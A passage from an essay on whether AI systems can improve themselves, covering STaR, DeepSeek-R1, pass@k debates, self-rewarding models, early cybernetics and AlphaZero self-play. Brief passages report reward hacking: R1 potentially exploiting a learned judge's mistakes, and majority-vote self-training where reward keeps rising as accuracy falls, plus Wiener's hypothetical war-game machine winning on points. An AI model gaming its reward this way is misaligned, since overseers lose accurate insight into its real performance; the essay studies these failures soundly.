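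The training loops that collapsed had no step for separating good outputs from bad ones. Shumailov and colleagues trained each model on whatever the previous one wrote. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list human filtering as future work. Wang, Niu and Li note that people select and edit machine-written text before it spreads, and that developers reward some outputs over others, but they also leave these effects for future work. These designs suit the question most of the researchers were asking, whether machine-written text on the web would spoil the training data of later models, but a developer who wanted a model to improve itself would have little reason to train it on everything it wrote.

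For that reason the experiments can't show that a loop with an outside check will fail. In the thermometer example, where each program learns only from its predecessor's output, the second program is worse than the first on average, but about 35% of the time its random error brings it closer to the true temperature. Nothing inside the loop identifies these cases. If someone with an accurate thermometer compared each new program with the old one and kept whichever was closer, the same random errors would make the programs more accurate on average, and eventually more accurate than the original 100 readings.

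## Experiments with models trained on their own selected output

In Shumailov's experiment, each model trained on everything its predecessor wrote. In a much older line of research, a program labels or solves examples, and the next version trains only on the results that are probably right.

In 1995 the computational linguist David Yarowsky used this kind of bootstrapping to teach a program to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. He gave the program a few reliable clues, such as "life" for the first sense and "manufacturing" for the second. The program labelled the passages containing these clues, found other words that often appeared with each sense, and used those words to label more passages. After several rounds it did about as well as programs that had learned from hand-labelled text.

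A program can learn from labels it made up. Suppose a jar holds 1,000 coins from two countries, and someone tells you the origin of two of them, one from each country. You measure all the coins and find two sizes, with one labelled coin of each size. You can now label the other 998, and you will probably be right. Your labels added no information beyond the two you were given, the measurements of the unlabelled coins, and the assumption that each country mints one size. If one country mints both sizes, you will confidently mislabel many coins.

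Yarowsky assumed that a word usually keeps one sense throughout a document. In 1998 Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced co-training, in which two classifiers sort web pages, one by the words on the page and the other by the words in links to it. Each trains the other with its most confident labels. This relies on either kind of evidence being enough by itself and the two rarely being misleading together. In Noisy Student, a Google project from 2020, an image classifier labelled 300 million unlabelled pictures. The researchers then trained a larger classifier on those labels, randomly distorting the pictures. They assumed that a distorted picture of a cat still shows a cat.

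All three methods had a large supply of real, unlabelled data. A language model that trains on its own answers generates most of its training data, so how it selects those answers matters more.

### STaR and the answer key

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied bootstrapping to a model that reasons in words. The name stands for Self-Taught Reasoner. They began with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, each with five options and a known answer. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). The loop has five steps:

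1. Show the model ten questions with written-out reasoning, then have it reason its way to an answer for every question in the set.
2. Keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer and throw away the rest.
3. For each question it got wrong, reveal the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. If the reasoning gets there, keep it, but remove the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept.
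5. Start again with the new model, and stop when the score stops rising.

The final model answered 72.5% of a separate set of questions correctly. GPT-J had scored 36.6% with the ten worked examples and no fine-tuning. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone.

The answer key is an outside check, because the model doesn't determine which option is right. It is also small. Each answer picks one option out of five, which takes at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the whole key contains at most about 22,600 bits. It contains no reasoning and was used only to choose which of the model's attempts to keep. Zelikman and colleagues also fine-tuned another copy of GPT-J on the same key to answer directly, without reasoning. That copy reached 60.0%, which is roughly what the key contributed. The other 12.5 points came from reasoning that GPT-J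 wrote itself, using what it had learned from its original training text.

Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on the definition. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, include any loop that runs without continuing human correction, even if it uses an outside verifier or a teacher model. STaR meets that definition, but its model does not judge its own output.

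The check also looks only at the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. If the model understands 30 questions out of 100 and guesses at the other 70, with one guess in five being right, about 14 of the 44 pieces of reasoning it keeps will be worthless. Zelikman and colleagues found this much less of a problem with addition, where a mistake in the working nearly always makes the total wrong. They also found that sampling more varied attempts at each question made the models worse, because more right answers with bad reasoning passed the check.

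Without the third step, revealing the answers, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a question it always gets wrong provides nothing to train on. Adding this step raised the score on the everyday questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on school mathematics problems. The model also has to be good enough to start the loop. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't do so even on arithmetic.

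### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the same kind of check on a much larger scale, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it trained a base model directly with reinforcement learning, without first training it on solutions written by people. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Each attempt received a reward if its result was correct, which a program checked by comparing the answer with a known one or by running the model's code on test cases. Attempts also received a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

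Training then compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a normalized score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

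DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model also wrote increasingly long reasoning and began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

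If each attempt is graded only right or wrong, 5.3 million grades carry at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, which is far less than the text that went into the base model. Computation was a much larger input. Some of it went into training, and some went into each answer, because the trained model reasons for longer. Its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, about four-fifths of the way through training.

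### The base model as a ceiling

If the verdicts contain so little information, perhaps the base model could already solve these problems and training only made the solutions come out more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is:

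1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves one time in a hundred counts as solved in 256 attempts about 92% of the time.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 2,000 competition problems and kept 821 others for testing. These are its scores, in percent:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
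|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model does much better than the model it started from when each gets one attempt per problem, but slightly worse when each gets 256. Its results with 256 attempts get worse as training continues. After the first 150 steps, most of the further gain in its one-attempt results is on problems it trained on.

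The set of solvable problems also shrank. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of the same 23 and no others. On a group of about 50 programming problems, another trained model lost four that its starting model could solve and gained one. Yue and colleagues concluded that the abilities of the trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". Of the methods they tested, only distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole curve.

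I would put less weight on the small losses than on the absence of large gains. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning methods on three sets of problems. With 256 attempts, the trained models beat the base model in 10 of the 18 comparisons, by at most 1.2 points, and were at most 2.1 points behind in the other eight. The scores with many attempts also include some luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

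### Replies to Yue

ProRL's developers argue that Yue's group stopped training too early, and they trained their own model, which has 1.5 billion weights, for longer. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined that model and several others with stricter statistics. Base models often write long, rambling answers, which the usual tests cut off and mark wrong. ProRL's base model hit a limit of about 8,000 tokens in 30.6% of its attempts and the trained model in only 2.0%, so some of the apparent gain came from the limit. Yang then raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. The trained model was ahead when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the base model overtook it by a small margin somewhere between the 12th and 63rd attempts. Two models with 7 billion weights each showed no reliable loss relative to their base models.

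Yang's results also varied widely between problems, which the averages hide. ProRL's base model solved two of the AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Training improved results on most of the hard problems, and the losses came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating a single wrong answer. It still failed on most of these when given the opening of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long.

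Another explanation is that the model learns nothing from problems it can't solve. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. This happens about 98% of the time with a problem that the model solves one time in a thousand. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this with a small amount of outside input. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts to find the edge of the model's ability. They picked 10 problems that it could barely solve and 10 just beyond its reach, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those, and then went back to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score with 256 attempts ended 9.8 points above the base models, compared with a 0.5-point drop under ordinary reinforcement learning.

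*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports more favorable results for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind that DeepSeek used. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a base model that solves a problem three times in a thousand will miss it in 256 attempts nearly half the time, and might well solve it in the next 256. A second experiment is more convincing. Training only on problems where all eight trial attempts had failed raised the score with 256 attempts above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. So part of the decline that Yue found may come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

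This is consistent with Cai's point about groups in which every attempt fails. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, eight attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time, but over a long training run some attempts will succeed, and the model can learn from those.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) followed individual questions through training and found that models lost correct solutions to more questions than they gained. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a method for preserving a model's ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from not losing those problems, and the researchers note that extending the model's reach further would still require something else, such as a teacher, search or tools. They tested only one family of models on two sets of mathematics problems.

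### Why gains on some problems cost others

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose a model solves problems either by algebra or by drawing a diagram, and picks each half the time. Of 100 problems, 60 can be solved only by algebra and 40 only by a diagram. The model solves 50 on average on the first attempt and almost all of them within ten. Algebra earns more rewards, so training pushes the model towards it. If it ends up choosing algebra 90% of the time, it solves 58 problems on average on the first attempt but only about 86 within ten.

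The proof requires, roughly, that each method solves some problems no other method can. If one method is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can switch to it and lose nothing. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of what a model can solve, but I think Liu assumes this from the start. The list of methods is fixed, and so is each method's chance of solving each problem, so training can only change how often the model picks each method. In the example, the model could never get better at algebra or discover a third method. The theorem explains well why a gain on some problems can come with losses on others, but it can't show whether models learn new methods.

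*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models trained this way do gain new skills, by getting better at small steps and combining them. The ten-step problem in the discussion of sharpening is an example. On a twenty-step problem, a model with 60% accuracy on each step would succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, so a success would be very unlikely to appear in 256 attempts. The same rise to 95% accuracy on each step would let it succeed about 36% of the time.

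*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts training as expanding a model's capabilities only if the model can now solve a problem that the base model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts. By that definition, the twenty-step problem shows only greater efficiency. Yue and colleagues limit the number of attempts because, as they point out, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But then whether training went "beyond" the base model depends on the limit, and the choice of 256 is arbitrary.

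A model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful if something can pick out the correct attempt, as a proof checker can. Without such a check, only the first-attempt score matters, and the trained model's is clearly higher.

Gains from recursive self-improvement may run out. On Yue's unseen problems, the gap between the scores with one attempt and with 256 fell from 59 points to 36 after training. If training only closes that gap, each round has less left to gain. Improvement could continue only if the score with many attempts also rises, and the clearest examples of that so far, distillation and Cai's curriculum, used a stronger teacher. Yang's training runs are consistent with this. Four versions of a small model trained by reinforcement learning fell behind their base model after about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version fine-tuned on example solutions stayed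 ahead throughout.

### Learning longer sums without an answer key

In one set of experiments, a model improved far beyond its starting point with no teacher. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny language model with 14 million weights on 2 million correct sums of numbers up to 16 digits long. They wrote the digits in reverse order, starting with the units, so that the model could carry as it went. Models like this usually fail on sums longer than those they trained on, but they can often handle one more digit.

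To use that extra digit, the researchers had the model answer 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, added its answers to the training data without correcting them, and trained it further. Then they did the same with 18 digits, and so on. The model ended up almost perfect on sums of 100-digit numbers. A model that learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 after about 100 rounds.

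This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the 2 million correct sums were more than enough to determine the rule for addition. The model had learned the rule in a form that worked only for numbers up to a certain length, and the loop extended it to longer ones.

Small errors can ruin such a loop. Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds, and if each round lost just 1% of the model's accuracy, about 43% would be left at the end. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, and it happened on harder tasks. With numbers written in the normal order, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The wrong answers were often too short, so the team discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a model that started with 10-digit sums stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

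Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The model was first trained on numbers of up to 5 digits, and after seven rounds of training on its own unfiltered answers, it got only 13.7% of 6-digit by 6-digit problems right. The researchers then trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On 5-digit by 6-digit problems, the copies averaged 31% accuracy, while the answers kept by the vote were 93.3% accurate. With both filters, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy on 9-digit numbers by round 31.

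The vote works because the copies seldom produce the same wrong answer, so an answer they agree on is more likely to be correct. On a maze task, voting did about as well as a program that checked whether each route was valid.

The more rounds of reverse addition or copying the model had been through, the further beyond its training data it could go in one step. So the researchers could increase the length of the problems in larger steps as training went on, instead of by one digit per round. With a faster schedule for multiplication, the models reached 10-digit numbers in 19 rounds instead of 41. This is a small version of the compounding that Good had in mind, but the learning method never changed, and the researchers chose the size of each step using test scores, which are outside information.

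Lee and colleagues had other advantages that a loop working on research problems wouldn't have. They could generate new problems of any chosen difficulty, and a sum with one more digit is only slightly harder than the last. They say that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for mathematics in general or for ordinary language. The method also fails if the model can't solve problems slightly harder than those it was first trained on. Without written-out intermediate steps, for example, it couldn't progress to harder multiplication problems at all.

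### When the model is its own judge

Lee's loop was self-judged because it used filters and no one checked the answers that the models trained on. Researchers have tried the same with ordinary language models. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early case in which Jiaxin Huang and others improved a model's reasoning without labelled answers by relying on agreement among its own attempts. Wang and colleagues' majority-vote loop works on the same principle.

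Agreement among answers is less useful when a task, such as writing a letter, can be done well in many ways. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta had a large model write several replies to each request and then score them itself. They trained the model to prefer the replies it had scored higher, and repeated the process. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and its scores came closer to human rankings. However, the researchers had first fine-tuned it on examples from people, including examples of how to judge replies.

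Repeatedly training a model on its own selected output narrows the gap between how well it judges answers and how well it writes them. Lee and colleagues credit Song's group, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), with identifying this as a key limit. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, but 60% of those it rates highest are right. Training on the highest-rated answers moves its accuracy towards 60%. Unless its judgement also improves, selection then has little left to add, and the gains shrink with each round. Song's group found that the gap does narrow as the training continues.

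A model's gains from self-training can reverse as well as stop. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used the majority vote among a model's own answers as the reward in reinforcement learning. The answers and the votes both improved at first, but performance collapsed after long enough training. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Early in training, its answers agree mostly when they are right, so the reward is a fair guide to accuracy. Training for agreement gradually destroys that connection, and the reward keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

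DeepSeek faced a similar problem with judges that it trained separately. For general requests with no checkable answer, it scored replies with a model trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, in which an earlier DeepSeek model had picked the better one. It used this reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training R1, the successor to R1-Zero, because longer use could lead R1 to exploit the judge's mistakes. It used no learned judges for mathematics and code.

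Models that revise their answers without retraining show the same weakness in several tests reviewed by Zhang and colleagues. A model that repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own work usually stops improving it after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revising a piece of reasoning often makes it worse. Some models failed to correct an error even when told where it was.

Lee's models kept improving for many more rounds, I think because of the tasks. Every sum has one right answer, the starting data determined the rule for finding it, and the copies seldom made the same mistake. Under those conditions, agreement among a model's answers is good evidence that they are right. But a model that misunderstands a topic because its training text was wrong will often make the same mistake in every attempt, and a vote will confirm it.

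## Self-play in board games

In self-play, a system faces itself or sets its own problems. When a program plays both sides of a board game, the rules alone determine the winner, which makes self-play a good test of the argument against self-improvement. People asked whether a system could improve beyond its inputs long before anyone could run the experiment. In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?"

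### Ashby, Wiener and Samuel

Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. A famous argument for the existence of God assumes that it can't. According to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, he answered that it can if it can use information from its own experience. He then counted the environment that supplied the information as part of the designer, and so as one of the machine's inputs.

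In a later paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", Ashby addressed the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. In his example, someone who needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green, makes a 1-bit selection by choosing Green. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a 15.6-bit selection. The secretary's extra bits come from the directory, just as the extra power of a stoker who keeps a factory running comes from the coal he shovels. A chess program that starts without a directory of good moves needs some other source for the extra bits.

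In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He cited checkers programs that could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He also thought this ability made such machines dangerous, because people might not understand what a machine was doing until it was too late to stop it.

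Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" except when a machine malfunctions (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*), and that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. Years later, commenting on Wiener's earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called it a level-headed assessment, in contrast with some of Wiener's later papers, such as the 1960 article.

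Samuel was mostly writing about intentions and Wiener's evidence was about skill, so both can be right. Samuel chose his program's only goal, winning at checkers. But he can't have given it the skill to beat him, because he didn't play that well himself.

### A game small enough to work by hand

Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A learner starts with these rules and an empty table with a row for each pile size. It plays random games against itself from piles of up to 14 stones and records, for each pile size, how often the player whose turn it is goes on to win.

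After enough games, the table will show that a player facing four stones wins only 33% of the time. The win rate is between 52% and 56% for five, six or seven stones, and 46% for eight. The learner found that four is a bad pile to face by applying the rules to random moves, without being told.

The learner now always leaves its opponent the pile with the lowest figure in the table. From five, six or seven stones it leaves four, and from nine, ten or eleven it leaves eight. These moves are all correct, but from 14 stones it leaves 13 when it should leave 12, because the table gives 49.5% for 13 and 49.6% for 12. Random players waste an advantage so often that having one this far from the end of the game barely changes the figures.

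The learner then plays a second round of games with its improved moves, again from piles of every size, and fills in a new table. The player facing 4, 8 or 12 stones now always loses, and the player facing any other pile up to 13 always wins. The new table corrects the mistake at 14. With bigger piles, each further round would extend correct play by at least one stone. The pattern is that the player facing a multiple of four loses, because the opponent can always take enough to make four stones between them. The rules determined this pattern before the first game, so in Shannon's sense the learner has gained no information, but it now never loses from a winning pile.

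### Checkers and backgammon

Checkers has far too many positions to store in a table, so a program has to estimate how good each one is. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that scored a position by measuring features, such as how many squares a player could move to, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. Samuel gave the program the rules and a rough list of features, but not the weights. For part of the training, one copy of the program adjusted its weights as it played against another copy whose weights stayed fixed. If the first copy won, the second received its weights. After 8 or 10 hours of machine time, the program played better than Samuel did.

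Samuel's checkers program soon stopped improving. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail, although it drew a hurried game in person. In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel blamed the stall on the list of features, which people had written and the program could not extend. A part of the system that learning could not change had limited the program's improvement, a point Schaul later argued in general.

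Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tried to do without such a list in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates each side's chance of winning. If it gives White 60% in one position and 70% after the next move, training shifts the earlier estimate towards 70%. The last estimate in each game shifts towards the actual result. Over many games, the results influence the estimates for earlier and earlier positions.

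At first the network received only the locations of the pieces. After 200,000 games against itself, it was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which learned from expert games and used hand-made features. When Tesauro gave the new network Neurogammon's features as well, it became much stronger than any earlier program. (*Backgammon Books*, an online catalogue, puts its training at 300,000 games.) This version lost 13 points over 51 games to top players in 1991 and 7 points over 38 games in 1992. A later version lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion.

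TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, almost every expert had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by exposing a piece on a valuable point. TD-Gammon played out each option thousands of times, choosing the moves itself, and the results favoured moving one of the back pieces instead. By 1995 nearly all experts had switched. The results alone would be weak evidence because they depended on the program's own choice of moves, but the first experts who tried the new opening did well in tournaments. The program had surpassed the experts' judgement on this point, which it could not easily have done by imitating their games.

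### How search trains the player

TD-Gammon looked only a move or two ahead. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play Go, looks much further ahead and then learns from what it finds. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, begin with a neural network that has random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training then repeats this cycle:

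1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a promising line of play to a position that the search has not yet examined, and the network estimates who is winning there.
2. The program averages the estimates that followed each possible move, and spends more simulations on the moves that are doing well.
3. It plays a move that received many simulations, and continues in this way, for both sides, to the end of the game.
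4. The rules determine who won.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the shares of simulations, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
6. The adjusted network guides the next games.

In each simulation, the program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate so far after that move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total number of simulations, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves the network rated as probable and moves that few simulations have tried.

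Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 30%. Further ahead in the search, the positions after A average a 40% chance of winning and those after B average 65%. With c set to 1, about 110 of the 1,600 simulations go to A and 1,490 to B. The network then trains towards 7% for A and 93% for B, so next time it will give B the higher probability before any search begins.

Shumailov's loop lacked this search step, so each model learned to imitate its predecessor's raw output. Here the network learns to imitate the much better player that results from combining it with 1,600 simulations. The search plays better than the network alone because it accounts for the opponent's replies, because errors in many separate estimates tend to cancel, and because the rules give the exact result whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game.

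Silver and colleagues rated the final network with and without search on the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. The network alone rated 3,055, and with five seconds of search per move it rated 5,185. The program therefore still depended heavily on computation after training.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's first opponent was AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero with a larger network then played AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and called the result AlphaZero. Each match in the table had 100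 games.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
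| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose evaluation methods people had refined over many years. Some chess programmers objected that the settings of the first match with AlphaZero handicapped Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and little memory. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match under conditions closer to a normal tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

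"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge," the AlphaGo Zero paper, compares a network trained through self-play with one of the same design trained to predict human experts' moves. The second network predicted those moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training, so accuracy at predicting human moves was no longer a good measure of playing strength.

### What went in

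AlphaZero's designers report building in the rules of each game and a network layout that matches the grid of the board. They also scaled the random variation added during training to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long chess and shogi games drawn. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. Neither program learned from human games, but people designed the learning method and the network, drawing on earlier research into image recognition.

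The rules determine exactly what position follows from any move and who won, so they serve as both a perfect simulator and a perfect judge. Everything else is computation, the equivalent of Ashby's coal. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games during its nine hours of chess training, which is about five years of work for one processor.

Two premises of the argument against self-improvement still hold. The trained network is a function of its inputs, namely the rules, the code, the random numbers and the amount of computation, which is why its Kolmogorov complexity hardly grows as it plays more games. Processing also added no information about chess that the rules lacked, because the rules already determine the value of every position. But the premise that better output needs something missing from the input fails. The rules of chess contain no advice on how to win, yet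 a program that started with little else became stronger than programs full of expert knowledge. This premise can be kept if the five processor-years count as input, but then the input was not fixed.

Self-play improved the systems' playing strength but not their ability to learn. The learning method stayed as its designers wrote it, and they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. A stronger network makes the search stronger, which produces better games to train on, so each round helps the next. But this feedback works only within one game, and it cannot raise play beyond the highest level possible in that game.

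### Equilibrium and cycles

In a game like chess or Go, where both players see everything and nothing depends on chance, every position has a fixed outcome under perfect play. A learner that reaches perfect play cannot improve further. Programs may be closer to perfect play in chess than in Go. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and 72 of AlphaZero's 100 games against Stockfish were draws.

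Perfect play guarantees the best result against a perfect opponent, but another strategy may do better against a weaker one. Wiener made this point about Admiral Nelson, whose risks against less experienced fleets would have been unwise against an ideal enemy.

In other games, each version of a program can beat the last without any overall progress. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Its successor trains against it and learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the next learns rock. Each version always beats its predecessor, yet the fourth is identical to the first. If each new version trains against all the earlier ones, their average play tends towards choosing each option a third of the time. This is the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, but it wins only a third of its games against someone who always plays rock.

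AlphaGo Zero's training showed no sign of cycles, in which new versions beat recent ones but lose to older ones, although earlier research had given reason to expect them. The team trained the program on its latest half a million games, and let a new version generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best. A match between two versions of one program could still miss a cycle, so AlphaGo Zero's wins against programs with a different history are better evidence of progress.

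### The weakness in KataGo

Tesauro warned in 1995 that in a game without dice, a program that only plays itself may reach a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well against itself. Self-play programs for checkers and Go had already had this problem. AlphaGo Zero's designers added random variation to its choice of moves to widen the range of positions it reached.

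KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns mainly by AlphaZero's method, plays far better than any person, but its training left a serious weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat it, and the program eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Their program plays Go badly and loses to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo beats. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo does not respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the group, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

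The rules of Go determine that the ring is in danger, and KataGo had perfect feedback throughout its training. But in its games against itself, neither side played this way often enough for the network to learn from it. This is a failure of what Schaul calls coverage.

Repairing the weakness has been difficult. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions containing such rings, repeated rounds of training KataGo against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat each of them, usually with another version of the ring. AlphaZero's kind of self-play can thus produce a player that is superhuman against nearly everyone but still some way from the equilibrium.

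### Games and open-ended tasks

Ashby doubted that chess was a good test for a thinking machine. Moving a rook one square can turn a winning position into a losing one, whereas in many practical problems a small change in the plan makes a small change in the result. Such smooth problems are easier than chess in this respect, because a search can improve by small steps. Backgammon is smoother than chess because of the dice, and Tesauro thought this was one reason TD-Gammon learned so well.

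In other respects games are much easier, because a program can play without a physical board, as fast as the computer allows. Tesauro noted that this advantage may disappear elsewhere, and gave the example of a trading program, which might have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from. If it made up price movements, it would learn about its assumptions, not the market. A chemist can't run 44 million experiments in nine hours, and no rules that people know how to write down would give the exact result of each one.

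Perfect scoring rules are also rare outside games. The rules of chess define winning, but a rule for scoring a research plan or an economic policy is somebody's attempt to describe what they want. Wiener considered a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war, which would have to practise on a war game because it could not learn from real wars. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. More practice would make it better at winning the game but would not reveal that the rules were wrong.

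## Language models that set their own problems

A chess program can practise indefinitely from one starting position because the moves make each game different, but a language model that practises reasoning needs a supply of problems. People wrote the problems used to train STaR and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and a model eventually stops learning from a fixed set. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly had a model write the problems too. A proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves.

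Something still has to decide which answers are right. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, do this in very different ways.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Andrew Zhao and colleagues built Absolute Zero, in which one model both proposes and solves problems about short Python programs. Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list. The solver may have to say what the program returns for 4, 9 and 2 (the answer is 4), find a list for which it returns 7, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer. The proposer's reward rises as the solver succeeds less often, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds.

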